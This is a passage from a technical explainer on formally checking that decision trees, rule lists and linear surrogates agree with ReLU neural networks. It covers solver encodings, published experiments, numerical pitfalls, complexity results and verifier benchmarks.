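| x1 ≥ 0.5, x2 ≤ 0.25 | 0 | maximum 0.25 | (1, 0.25) | yes |
| x1 ≥ 0.5, x2 ≥ 0.25 | 1 | minimum −0.25 | (0.5, 0.25) | no |

All four leaves fail the agreement check, as the geometry in the first section implied. But two of the solver's points lie just outside the leaf it was checking, which matters when someone tries to confirm them.

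### Rule lists, linear formulas and ensembles

A rule in an ordered list applies only to inputs that match no earlier rule, so the query for each rule must include the negation of every earlier condition. Take the list "if x1 > 0.5 and x2 > 0.5, answer 1; otherwise answer 0". If the user checks the second rule over the whole square, the solver returns (1, 1), where N is 1. This is a false alarm because the first rule already handles that input correctly. With the first condition negated, the maximum of N is 0.5, at (0.5, 1) for example, which is a real disagreement with the rule's answer of 0.

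Negating a rule's condition can turn a box into an L-shape. For example, "not (x1 > 0.5 and x2 > 0.5)" means "x1 ≤ 0.5 or x2 ≤ 0.5". An SMT solver accepts the "or" directly. For a MILP, the user can add binary variables or cut the L into two boxes, one with x1 ≤ 0.5 and the other with x1 > 0.5 and x2 ≤ 0.5. The number of pieces can multiply with each earlier rule, so rules near the end of a long list may take the longest to check.

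For a linear surrogate, the natural measure of agreement is the largest absolute difference between g and N. The absolute value isn't linear, but the user can maximise g − N and N − g separately and take the larger result. With g(x) = x1 + x2 − 1, the maximum of g − N is 0 and the maximum of N − g is 0.5, reached at the origin, so 0.5 is the smallest ε for which g and N satisfy ε-agreement on the square.

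An ensemble of trees adds up several outputs, so the query must encode the ensemble as well as the network. For an SMT solver, each tree becomes a nested if-then-else expression. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) uses this encoding to check models of ground movement against physical requirements. In a MILP, every leaf gets a binary variable, and the variables in each tree must sum to 1, so the solver selects one leaf per tree. Further inequalities connect each leaf variable to the thresholds on its path. All the trees share the same x, so the solver can't select a leaf that requires x1 ≤ 0.3 in one tree and one that requires x1 > 0.5 in another.

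The user can also list the possible combinations of leaves in advance. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019), in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, do this with a tool called VoTE, which follows paths through all the trees and lists only the combinations that some input can reach. For example, two trees with one split each, at x1 = 0.3 and x1 = 0.5, have four combinations of leaves, but only three contain any inputs. Each reachable combination corresponds to a box of inputs on which the ensemble's output is constant, so a user could check each box against a network, as with the leaves of a single tree. They checked ensembles without comparing them to a network, and found the method practical for up to 25 trees of depth up to 20 on data with few features.

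### What the 2022 experiments found

Eleftheriadis and colleagues compared networks with one hidden layer to networks with two. The networks either recognised three consecutive 1s in a string of ten bits or classified handwritten digits from the MNIST data set. They used the solver Z3 on a laptop, with a limit of ten minutes per query. The table gives some of their results for label agreement.

| Task | Hidden units | Parameters | Result | Time |
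|---|---|---|---|---|
| bits | 10 against 5 + 5 | 132 and 97 | counterexample | 0.23 s |
| bits | 35 against 15 + 15 | 457 and 437 | proof | 182 s |
| bits | 150 against 40 + 40 | 1,952 and 2,162 | counterexample | 450 s |
| bits | 200 against 50 + 50 | 2,602 and 3,202 | time-out | 600 s |
| digits | 10 against 10 + 10 | 7,960 and 8,070 | counterexample | 41 s |
| digits | 50 against 50 + 50 | 39,760 and 42,310 | out of memory | 230 s |
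| digits | 200 against 200 + 200 | 159,010 and 199,210 | counterexample | 118 s |

For the 13 pairs, the solver found nine counterexamples and one proof, and left three pairs undecided. It found an input on which two large digit networks disagree faster than it proved that two tiny bit networks agree, so size alone doesn't explain the solving times. The solver can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample, but to prove agreement it has to rule out every combination of cases.

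The researchers also compared networks with exact copies of themselves. Z3 proved agreement even for a network with 5.6 million parameters, in about 26 minutes. But this is poor evidence that the method scales. When they changed a single parameter in a copy of the smallest digit network, the label query, which had taken under 3 seconds, timed out. After two changes, none of the equivalence queries finished. Exact copies were probably easier to check because identical networks produce identical formulas, whereas a surrogate with a different structure does not produce the same formulas as the network.

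A third task compared versions of a network that steers a car to keep it in its lane, saved after 30, 35 and 40 rounds of training. Z3 took about 2 seconds to show that any two versions differ on some input. It could not determine within ten minutes, for any pair, whether they differ by more than 0.5, about a quarter of the steering range.

The bit task may not need a solver. Ten bits have 1,024 combinations, so if the claim covers only those inputs, running both networks on all of them proves or refutes it.

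These times don't show the limits of current verifiers. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) report in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that the most effective verifiers now combine branch and bound with linear bounds that they optimise as they run. These verifiers can handle networks with more than a million neurons for some properties, such as keeping the same label under small changes to one input. That figure doesn't apply directly to surrogates, because a leaf box is usually much larger than the neighbourhood of a single input.

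### The worst error of a network controller

Control engineers face a version of this problem in which the neural network is the copy. *Model predictive control* (MPC) chooses each action by solving an optimisation problem over a forecast of the next few steps. This can be too slow for a small on-board computer, so engineers train a ReLU network to copy the resulting control law. For a linear system with linear constraints and a quadratic cost, the law is piecewise linear, like the network, so a single MILP can encode both and maximise the difference between their actions.

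*Robust stabilization of polytopic systems via fast and reliable neural network-based approximations* (Fabiani and Goulart, 2022) derives how small this difference needs to be for a related family of controllers. Let Ψ(x) measure how far the system's state x is from its target, and suppose the original controller multiplies Ψ by at most λ < 1 at each step. If the network's action differs from the original controller's by at most e, the next value of Ψ is at most λΨ(x) + τe, where τ depends on the system.

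Let ρ be a slower rate between λ and 1, and let b be a small distance. If τe ≤ (ρ − λ)b, then whenever Ψ(x) is at least b, its next value is at most λΨ(x) + (ρ − λ)Ψ(x) = ρΨ(x). The state moves towards the target until Ψ is at most b, and then stays that close. For example, with λ = 0.8, ρ = 0.9, b = 0.1 and τ = 2, the network's error can be at most 0.005. The argument needs a bound on the error at every state, so a small average error on test data isn't enough.

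Sosnin and Tsay (2024), in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, measured how often a solver can compute the worst error. They used 100 deep networks (six layers of 10 units) and 100 wide ones (one layer of 60) to imitate an MPC law for a system with four state variables. Given an hour per network and the simplest bounds on the units, the solver finished 67 of the deep networks and 19 of the wide ones. With the tightest bounds, it finished 73 and 25. Computing the tightest bounds took only about 5 seconds for a deep network, so tightening them was worthwhile. Many networks remained unsolved, although each had only 60 hidden units.

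Sosnin and Tsay suspect that encoding the MPC law causes much of the difficulty, and a second experiment supports this. They asked how far the system could move in four steps under the network's control, which requires four copies of the network but no copy of the MPC law. The solver finished for all 100 wide networks, whichever bounds it used. This counts in favour of single trees as surrogates, because they add only a box to the query.

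### Checks on extracted trees and rules

Few published studies check an extracted tree or rule set against the network it came from. In September 2025, Wurm knew of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules. The closest precedent is probably Prophecy, a tool whose basic method dates from 2019. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman describe the current version in *Prophecy* (2025).

Prophecy's rules set conditions on neurons inside the network rather than on input features. The tool runs the network on a data set, records the neurons' values at one layer, and trains a decision tree to predict the network's label from them. Each path to a leaf with only one label becomes a rule. To prove a rule, Prophecy calls Marabou, a solver built for neural networks, once for each class other than the one the rule predicts.

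In the MNIST example, Marabou proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. For a rule for the digit 2, it excluded the digits 4 to 9 but timed out on 0, 1 and 3, and the whole process took 20 minutes. The difference may be partly because the rule for 5 sets thresholds on the last layer, which has one neuron per digit, while the rule for 2 uses the on/off states of neurons one layer earlier.

Prophecy checks each rule only inside a box around the training images that satisfy it, so a proof may not cover other inputs that satisfy the rule. If the first attempt fails, the tool shrinks the region. The last attempt covers only a single training image and always succeeds, so anyone who uses the result needs to know which attempt produced it.

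*Towards Verifiable Transformers* uses a surrogate to compare a program with a part of a language model that is too complicated to encode for the solver. It first tests every input in a finite set to show that the surrogate matches the model's part, then uses the solver to show that the program matches the surrogate. If both steps cover the same inputs, the program matches the model's part on all of them.

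Other work verifies properties of the extracted tree without proving that it agrees with the network. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) reports that trees extracted from a team of five agents matched the original networks on 97.9% of sampled decisions. The verification took 52 minutes and checked only the trees. Its results are valid if the agents run on the trees, but if they run on the original networks, the proofs don't cover the 2.1% of sampled decisions that differ or the situations that those decisions lead to.

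### Errors in the encoding

A solver's proof applies only to the formulas it receives. If they don't describe the deployed network, the extracted model can disagree with that network somewhere in the region even though the proof is correct.

Bounds on the units often cause trouble. Bounds that are too tight can produce a false proof, while bounds that are too loose only slow the search. Suppose someone checks the leaf with x1 ≤ 0.5 and x2 ≤ 0.75 but copies u = 0.5 from the smaller box. The constraints h ≤ 0.5a and h ≥ z then exclude every input with z above 0.5. These are the inputs with x1 + x2 above 1, where the tree and N disagree. The solver therefore returns a maximum of 0, and the leaf wrongly passes the check.

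A simple test that reveals this mistake is to fix x at a known input, such as (0.45, 0.70), and solve for N(x). The right answer is 0.15, but with the wrong bound the solver reports that the constraints have no solution. A correct encoding always has a solution here, because a network has an output for every input. The test is worth repeating on many inputs, including the corners of each box, with each answer compared to the deployed network's output.

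Preprocessing is easy to leave out of the encoding because it often sits in a separate piece of code. Suppose the deployed system divides each feature by 0.9 before passing it to N, and the solver correctly proves that N gives label 0 whenever both inputs are at most 0.5. If a user enters (0.5, 0.5), the network receives (0.556, 0.556), its score is 0.11 and the label is 1. Scaling of this kind is linear and easy to add to the encoding. The order of the preprocessing steps can matter too. In *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2018) treat this as a separate equivalence question, asking whether a network gives the same outputs when two preprocessing steps are swapped.

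Replaying a counterexample through the complete deployed system catches many of these errors. When the solver proves agreement, there is no counterexample to replay, so the comparison on known inputs is even more important for a surrogate that passes every check than for one that fails.

### Time-outs, boundaries and ties

A time-out means that the solver found neither a proof nor a counterexample. A script that accepts every leaf without a counterexample will count a time-out as a proof. Prophecy counts time-outs as failures, which is the safe choice. One sign of the mistake is that more leaves pass when the time limit is shorter.

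A branch-and-bound solver that is stopped early can still provide a proof, because it has an upper bound on the maximum at every stage. If that bound is 0 or less, the leaf passes. For a linear surrogate, the current bound on the difference is a valid ε, though it may be large. In Sosnin and Tsay's worst-error problem, however, the relaxed problem has no finite maximum, so stopping early may give no useful bound.

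Strict inequalities cause a different problem. MILP solvers work with regions that include their edges, so they replace x2 > 0.75 with x2 ≥ 0.75. For the second leaf of the example tree, the solver returns (0, 0.75) as a counterexample. The tree sends this point to the leaf below, which gives the same label as N, so the counterexample appears to be false. The second leaf still can't be accepted, because it contains (0, 0.76), where N is −0.24 and disagrees with the leaf's label.

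Including a box's edges can also make a true claim fail. N gives label 1 to every input in the box where both inputs exceed 0.5. With the edges included, the minimum is 0, at (0.5, 0.5), and the box fails. An SMT solver handles the strict inequality and proves the claim. With a MILP, the user can start the box slightly higher, for example at 0.501, and leave the thin strip uncertified. The gap has to be larger than the solver's tolerance, often about 10⁻⁶, so moving to the next 32-bit floating-point number above 0.5, only about 6 × 10⁻⁸ away, is not enough. Features that take whole numbers avoid the problem, because x > 3 is the same as x ≥ 4.

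When classes tie, Eleftheriadis and colleagues, like Yajima and Matsui, choose the one with the lowest number. A leaf labelled c therefore passes only if, throughout its region, the network's score for c is higher than the score for every lower-numbered class and at least as high as the score for every higher-numbered class. Checking only that the maximum of a rival's score minus c's score is not positive is slightly too lenient for lower-numbered rivals, because it accepts ties, which go to the lower-numbered class.

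### Rounding errors in the solver and the network

Computers usually store numbers in floating-point format, with a limited number of digits, and round after each operation. According to *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025), nearly all MILP solvers use this format and accept small violations of the constraints. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presents efficient ways to find inputs that disprove the results of two network verifiers, which are wrong because of floating-point errors.

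The risk of numerical error seems small for most queries. *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming* (2024) rechecked the decisions of the solver SCIP on general optimisation problems and found that almost all were correct in exact arithmetic. The more worrying errors occurred on problems with no exact solution, where SCIP sometimes accepted a slightly invalid point and wrongly discarded part of the search. Stricter tolerances only partly fixed this. A search for disagreements has no solution exactly when the surrogate agrees with the network, so this weakness affects the cases where a proof of agreement is possible.

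Exact arithmetic removes these errors, but it is slower. SMT solvers generally use it already. SCIP 10.0 introduced an exact mode for MILPs and can write a certificate that a separate program can verify. *Verified Linear Programming via Tolerance-Aware Precision Boosting* (2026) describes a faster compromise for problems without binary variables, which solves them in floating point and then confirms the answer with exact arithmetic.

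A certificate can be simple. For the box where both inputs are at most 0.5, the negated claim is N(x) > 0. If the hidden unit is off, N is −0.5, which contradicts the negated claim. If it is on, N(x) > 0 requires x1 + x2 > 1, but adding x1 ≤ 0.5 and x2 ≤ 0.5 gives x1 + x2 ≤ 1. By *Farkas' lemma*, whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them produces such a contradiction. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes certificates for Marabou that consist of a tree of cases with these contradictions. A small program can check them, so users don't have to trust the solver.

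The deployed network also rounds its calculations, and a solver's certificate covers rounding only if the encoding models it. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), which never decreases in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, it gives 0.9375 at 15 but about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger input. A solver that assumes exact arithmetic can therefore prove a monotonicity rule that the deployed program violates.

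Checking the program directly would close this gap, but the tools aren't ready. Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code. On average, the verifiers were right on 11% of them and wrong on 3%, and they couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time. Standard file formats for networks also omit details that affect rounding, such as the order in which the hardware adds numbers.

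A more practical approach is to leave a margin. If rounding changes N by at most η, the user can require the maximum of N in a leaf labelled 0 to be at most −η instead of 0. The box where both inputs are at most 0.5 fails this stricter test because its maximum is exactly 0. Lowering both limits to 0.499 reduces the maximum to −0.002, and this margin of 0.002 is far larger than the rounding error of a few 32-bit additions. For a deep network, the user has to calculate η for the actual hardware and number format, and the 16-bit and 8-bit formats common on AI chips make η much larger.

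## Judging beforehand whether the check will finish

Experiments by Eleftheriadis and colleagues showed that a network's size is a poor guide to how long a check will take. Complexity theory gives a reason to doubt that any method will always be fast. A user can still roughly estimate the time from the network, the region and a few quick tests.

### What coNP-complete means

A single input can show that the two models disagree, and anyone can confirm this by running both models on it, but no single input can prove that they agree over the whole region.

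A yes-or-no question is in *coNP* if every "no" has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. "Does this rule hold for this network?" is in coNP because a counterexample is evidence of this kind. A *coNP-complete* question is a coNP question that is at least as hard as every other question in the class. No known method answers a coNP-complete question quickly in every case.

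Wurm proved that checking propositional, oblique, M-of-N and monotonicity rules on ReLU networks is coNP-complete. This required showing both that the problem is coNP-hard and that it is in coNP.

### Turning a logic puzzle into a network

To show hardness, Wurm starts from 3SAT, a standard hard problem. It asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a formula such as

(A or B or C) and (not A or not B or C).

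Each bracket is a *clause*, and each entry in it, such as "A" or "not B", is a *literal*. The reduction turns any such formula into a ReLU network, using a small gadget that clips a number to the range from 0 to 1:

f(t) = ReLU(ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1))

- Each variable becomes an input x between 0 and 1. The literal "A" becomes f(2x − 1), which is positive only if x is above 0.5, and "not A" becomes f(1 − 2x), which is positive only if x is below 0.5.
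- Each clause becomes f(sum of its three literals), which is positive only if at least one literal is.
- With q clauses, the output is ReLU(sum of the clauses − (q − 1)), which reaches 1 only if every clause equals 1.

For the formula above, the input (1, 0, 0) makes both clauses 1, so the output is 1. The input (1, 1, 0) makes the second clause 0, so the output is 0.

If an assignment satisfies the formula, the network outputs 1 at the matching corner of the cube. If no assignment does, the network outputs 0 everywhere in the cube, because rounding every input to 0 or 1 gives an assignment that violates some clause. The literals in that clause were already 0 before rounding, so the clauses add up to at most q − 1. The rule "if every input is between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" therefore holds exactly when the formula has no solution.

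The network is also small, with about 1,800 ReLU units for a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses. A method that checked every rule quickly would therefore solve 3SAT quickly.

For this network, the surrogate is a tree with a single leaf that always outputs 0. No simpler surrogate exists that could make the check easier. Because the network's output is either 0 everywhere or 1 somewhere, ε-agreement is as hard to decide as exact agreement, even with a tolerance as generous as ε = 0.9.

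### A short witness for every violation

To show that rule checking is in coNP, Wurm needs short evidence against every false rule. The evidence records which units are on and which of the rule's linear inequalities hold, rather than the input itself. For an M-of-N rule, it also lists which conditions are met. With all of this fixed, the network is linear. Solving a linear program, which takes polynomial time, then either finds an input that matches the record or shows that none exists.

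In the example tree, the leaf with x1 ≤ 0.5 and x2 ≤ 0.75 has label 0. The record "the hidden unit is on and the output is positive" adds the inequalities x1 + x2 ≥ 0.5 and x1 + x2 > 1, and a linear program can return the violation (0.45, 0.70). With the unit off, N is −0.5, so no violation exists.

k undecided units give up to 2^k on/off patterns, a limit that exceeds a billion for 30 units. Any one pattern is quick to check, but a practical verifier needs ways to discard many at once.

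Checking rules against each other can be just as hard as checking them against a network. Wurm proved that deciding whether a set of propositional rules is consistent, or whether it is exhaustive, is coNP-hard.

### Comparing two networks, or a tree with an ensemble

Teuber and colleagues proved that deciding Top-1 equivalence of two ReLU networks over a region bounded by linear inequalities is coNP-complete. Earlier work had shown the same for ε-agreement. They started from the problem of finding an input that satisfies given constraints on one network, and built two networks that choose different classes for some input exactly when that problem has a solution. This construction requires a version of the problem with only strict inequalities, so they first proved that this version is hard.

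Trees are easier to compare with each other. According to Vidal and Ferry, inspecting the leaves is enough to decide in polynomial time whether two trees are equal. Two trees with 20 leaves each have at most 400 pairs of leaves to compare, and they are equal only if the leaves in every overlapping pair have the same label.

Comparing one tree with an ensemble is much harder. Vidal and Ferry report that Vidal and Schiffer proved this problem NP-hard in 2020, so a fast method for it would also solve 3SAT quickly. This is because an ensemble can encode clauses like those in the previous example. The clause "A or B or C" fits in a four-leaf tree that outputs 1 if the clause is true and 0 otherwise. The ensemble can add up one such tree per clause and output 1 only if the total equals the number of clauses. It then matches a one-leaf tree that always outputs 0 exactly when the formula has no solution.

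### Earlier checks of rules and surrogates

Wurm reported knowing of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules. This claim is too strong if it covers surrogates in general, because Teuber and colleagues cite seven earlier papers on proving that two networks are equivalent. They list student–teacher training, in which one network learns to imitate another, among the applications.

LinearizeNN, a set of verification problems from 2024, is an even closer match. It uses several linear models, each with its own region and error band, to approximate a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. The task is to prove that the network's output stays inside each model's band throughout that model's region, which would certify agreement with a linear surrogate. Checking the band requires the input as well as the output, so the network has added connections that copy the input to the output layer. This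 turns the claim into a rule of the kind Wurm studies.

According to Ladner and colleagues, nine tools settled all 60 LinearizeNN problems in the 2026 verification competition, reporting 59 claims true and one false. One of the nine, SobolBox, estimates output ranges from samples, so its reports that a claim is true aren't proofs. The competition also includes "if-then" properties from 2022 for networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts. These properties have the form of propositional rules, but nothing suggests that an algorithm extracted them from the networks.

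The remark is easier to defend for rules that a rule-extraction algorithm has expressed in terms of input features. Wurm's complexity results for whole rule sets also appear to be new. But someone who wants to check a surrogate can start from existing tools and test problems.

### Worst cases and ordinary cases

A hardness proof shows that no known method will finish in a reasonable time on some networks, but a particular trained network may not be one of them. Vidal and Ferry make the same point about NP-hard problems generally, and report that MILP solvers have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly because of better hardware.

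The competition includes networks built from 100 3SAT formulas, each with up to 100 variables. Half of the formulas have a solution. Four tools answered all 100 correctly, within about 100 seconds each. Random formulas of this size are easy for modern logic solvers, so the result doesn't contradict the theory. Two other tools, NNV and n2v, found all 50 counterexamples but completed none of the 50 proofs.

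Across the whole competition, too, a simple search finds most of the known counterexamples, while proofs usually need a stronger tool. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, searches for counterexamples by following the network's slope, then tries to prove the claim using bounds without splitting. On the main set of 3,373 problems, it found 1,007 counterexamples and reported 544 proofs, compared with 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs for the winner, α,β-CROWN.

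The choice of solver can also decide whether a check is feasible. Yang, Tan and colleagues explain in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* that translating a binarized network into logical clauses can produce millions of variables for only a few hundred neurons. Their solver instead handles each neuron's constraint directly. It produced independently checkable proofs for 99% of the true robustness claims they tested, compared with 62% for the best earlier method.

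### What drives the time

The number of features that vary often matters more than the number of parameters. A verifier can cut a region into smaller boxes, but halving the range of each of d features gives 2^d boxes, which is 4 for two features, 32 for five and over a billion for thirty. In the competition, four tools with sound proofs settled every problem on a set of networks with two inputs and up to 67 million parameters, many of them zero. On a set with six inputs and 275 parameters, only two tools proved anything, though the time limit was also shorter, at about half a minute instead of ten minutes.

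Undecided units, which are on for some inputs in the region and off for others, matter because each can double the number of patterns. ReluSplitter, another set of competition problems, shows this with networks rewritten to have more undecided units without changing what they compute. For example, a unit that is always on outputs its weighted sum z. The expression ReLU(z − 1) − ReLU(1 − z) + 1 also equals z, but both of its units are undecided if z ranges from 0 to 2.

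A larger region usually leaves more units undecided, but training can offset this. Ladner and colleagues include results for image classifiers trained to keep their answer when every pixel value changes slightly. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN timed out on 6.6% of images for a network trained and tested with changes of up to 2/255 of the pixel range. A wider network timed out on 14.3%. The first design, trained and tested with changes of up to 8/255, timed out on 1.3%, but its accuracy on unaltered images was 57% instead of 84%.

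The closer a region is to the decision boundary, the more precise the bounds have to be. On the box where both inputs are at most 0.5, the whole square's loose bounds are enough to prove that N never exceeds 0.3, but proving that N never exceeds 0 requires splitting or tighter bounds. A leaf whose edge touches the boundary is therefore among the hardest to certify.

### Many small leaves or a few large ones

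Smaller leaf boxes usually leave fewer units undecided. N's hidden unit is undecided over the unit square as a whole, but in the example tree's four leaves it is undecided only in the one with x1 ≤ 0.5 and x2 ≤ 0.75. In the other three, z is never negative, so N is linear and the solver has nothing to split.

More leaves also mean more queries. A box with 40 undecided units has up to 2^40 patterns, about a trillion. If the user cuts it into 1,024 boxes with 20 undecided units each, the total falls to 2^30, about a billion. If each smaller box still has 35, the total rises to 2^45, about 35 trillion. Cutting a box into 2^m pieces reduces this worst-case count only if each piece has more than m fewer undecided units. Real solvers skip most patterns, so the count is useful for comparing options but not for predicting running times.

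A tree with many leaves can still have large boxes. A leaf at depth five restricts at most five features, so with 30 features, at least 25 keep their full range. Splitting the boxes further on those features makes the queries easier without changing the tree's answers, and the user can leave these extra splits out of the tree that readers see.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The table gives results from Ladner and colleagues for problems with different kinds of region.

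| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Region | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of controllers (cersyve) | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | whole range of states | 12 of 12 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | ranges of flight states | 186 of 186 |
| Linear surrogates (LinearizeNN) | 203,000 | 4 | one region per linear model | 60 of 60 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | boxes around rewordings | 1,080 of 1,080 |
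| Indoor objects (MetaRoom) | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | camera shifts of about 0.01 mm | 99 of 100 |
| Small photographs (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | slight pixel changes | 178 of 200 |
| Vision transformers (ViT) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | pixel changes of up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
| Large photographs (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 1–150,528 | pixel changes | 18 of 18 |

The ViT figure leaves out ACT, a tool that reported proofs for all 200 problems. That problem set excludes images with easily found counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed, and ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other problems. Vibecheck, written in two months with an AI coding tool, came second overall and had no such errors.

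The first three rows are the most relevant to surrogates, because their regions cover a substantial range of each input. Progress on these problems has been fast. Some of the ACAS Xu checks originally took days or never finished, but three tools now settle all of them within about two minutes each. The image results are less encouraging for trees, because a change of 1/255 in either direction covers less than 1% of a pixel's range, while a leaf that doesn't test the pixel covers the whole range.

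Large language models are much further out of reach. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, keeps the same most likely next word fragment when its internal representation of a text changes slightly. At a radius of 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 samples. A smaller safety factor raised this to 54%, but some certificates at that setting were false. The larger factor produced no false certificates in 450 tests across two models, which supports but does not prove the method's soundness.

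GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 1,400 times as many as this version of GPT-2. The regions are also far too small for a surrogate, which would have to cover many different texts rather than tiny changes to one. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers for large networks are usually *incomplete*, meaning that their proofs are sound but the verifiers may fail to settle a claim. A check with such a tool finishes but may return "unknown".

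### Estimating feasibility before starting

1. Count the queries, one per leaf and rival class. With a limit of two minutes each, 180 queries take up to six hours on one machine.
2. For each leaf, count the features that vary and note how much of their range remains. Up to about six features with wide ranges is familiar territory for current verifiers. Hundreds of features with wide ranges are not.
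3. Search every leaf for counterexamples with random inputs and a slope-following search. A leaf with a counterexample needs repair, not a proof.
4. Compute bounds on every unit and count the undecided ones. With none, the network is linear on the leaf. With 20, even trying every pattern takes only about a million linear programs.
5. Record the smallest lead that the leaf's label has over any rival in the samples. If it is close to zero, consider a margin band before spending hours on exact agreement.
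6. Run the verifier on 20 leaves chosen at random, and separately on the largest ones. If all 20 random leaves finish, the share of leaves that would time out is below 14% with 95% confidence. The average time is less informative, because a few slow queries can take up most of the total.
7. Decide in advance what to do with leaves that time out. The options include splitting them further, shrinking the region, retraining the network to be easier to verify, and leaving those leaves uncertified.

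## Bounding the error of linear and polynomial surrogates

The checks so far start from a finished surrogate. For a linear or polynomial surrogate, the user can instead build the formula and its certificate in one calculation. The method replaces each ReLU with a simpler function plus an error term that bounds the replacement's error, and carries both through the network layer by layer. This produces a formula in the input features with a proved error bound ε. The calculation is much faster than finding the worst error with a mixed-integer solver, but ε is often larger than the true worst error.

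### Carrying a linear function through the network

Suppose a unit's weighted sum z lies between l and u on the region, with l negative and u positive. The straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph has slope λ = u/(u − l) and never falls below the graph. The parallel line through the origin, λz, never rises above it. The vertical distance between the lines is −λl, so the line halfway between them is always within half that distance of the ReLU:

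max(0, z) = λz − λl/2 + error, with |error| ≤ −λl/2

If the unit is always on or always off, it is already linear and adds no error.

Teuber and colleagues apply this rule to *zonotopes*. A zonotope expresses each quantity as a constant plus multiples of symbols that range independently from −1 to 1. On the unit square, x1 = 0.5 + 0.5e1 and x2 = 0.5 + 0.5e2, so the hidden unit of N receives z = 0.5 + 0.5e1 + 0.5e2. Setting both symbols to −1 and then to 1 gives l = −0.5 and u = 1.5. The slope is therefore 0.75, the error is at most 0.1875, and a new symbol e3 represents that error:

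N(x) = 0.0625 + 0.375e1 + 0.375e2 + 0.1875e3

Converting e1 and e2 back into features gives the surrogate g(x) = 0.75s − 0.6875, where s = x1 + x2. This surrogate is within 0.1875 of N everywhere on the square.

In a deeper network, the next layer takes weighted sums of expressions like this one, and every undecided unit adds another symbol. At the output, the input symbols give the linear surrogate, and the absolute values of the other coefficients add up to ε. Keeping the symbols separate lets some errors cancel. If one path through the network adds this unit's output and another subtracts it, the e3 terms cancel, whereas a method that stored only intervals would add the two errors.

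No linear surrogate for N has a smaller worst error than g. The point (0.25, 0.25) is a quarter of the way from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so any linear function's value there is three quarters of its value at (0, 0) plus a quarter of its value at (1, 1). N equals −0.5 and 1 at those two corners, so a linear function within ε of N at both is at least −0.125 − ε at (0.25, 0.25). N is −0.5 there, so the function must also be at most −0.5 + ε. Both can hold only if ε is at least 0.1875. The proved bound matches the best possible error here because N has only one hidden unit. In deeper networks the errors of many units accumulate, and the bound is usually loose.

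### Separate lower and upper lines

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which bounds each unit's activation function with one line above and one below that don't have to be parallel. For an undecided ReLU, the lower line can be az for any a from 0 to 1.

CROWN works backwards from the output, one layer at a time, until only input features remain. For an upper bound, it replaces each unit's output with the upper line if that output's coefficient is positive and with the lower line if it is negative. For a lower bound, it swaps the two lines. The network's output then lies between two linear functions throughout the region, and a simple formula gives their highest and lowest values over a box.

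If the slopes are equal, CROWN reduces to Fast-Lin, an earlier method that uses the same parallel lines as the zonotope rule. Allowing different slopes improved certified robustness bounds by up to 26% in the experiments. CROWN handled a network with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

For N on the square, the upper line gives N(x) ≤ 0.75s − 0.5. The best lower line depends on the claim:

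- With a = 0, N(x) ≥ −0.5, which is N's exact minimum.
- With a = 0.75, N(x) ≥ 0.75s − 0.875, which gives the surrogate g and its error of 0.1875.
- With a = 1, N(x) ≥ s − 1, which proves that N gives label 1 wherever s exceeds 1.

The last bound certifies every point with label 1. With a = 0.75, the lower bound is positive only where s exceeds 7/6, so it misses some of these points. But a = 1 is worse for building a single formula with small error. The line halfway between s − 1 and the upper line is 0.875s − 0.75, and the two bounds guarantee only that it is within 0.25 of N.

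### A small score error can still give wrong labels

The surrogate g is positive when s exceeds 11/12, while N is positive when s exceeds 1, so they disagree on the strip in between, which makes up 8.0% of the square. The surrogate s − 1 gives every point the same label as N, although its largest score error is more than twice that of g.

| Surrogate | Largest score error | Share of the square with the wrong label |
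|---|---|---|
| 0.75s − 0.6875 | 0.1875 | 8.0% |
| 0.75s − 0.75 | 0.25 | 0% |
| s − 1 | 0.5 | 0% |

The middle row is g lowered by 0.0625. Any linear surrogate that gets all the labels right must equal zero on the diagonal, so it has the form c(s − 1) with c positive. The error is smallest when c = 0.75. Requiring correct labels therefore adds 0.0625 to the score error here, and a method that only minimises the score error would never produce that surrogate.

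An error bound certifies some labels, because if g is within ε of N, their labels agree wherever |g(x)| exceeds ε. A user can therefore tell from the surrogate's score whether its label is guaranteed. This condition holds on 56.9% of the square for g, but on only 25% for s − 1 with ε = 0.5, even though every label s − 1 gives is correct. Recording the errors in each direction separately helps, because N is never below s − 1, so label 1 is certified wherever s − 1 gives it. But someone who needs label agreement should choose and check the surrogate for that purpose instead of relying on a small ε.

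### Where the network is exactly linear

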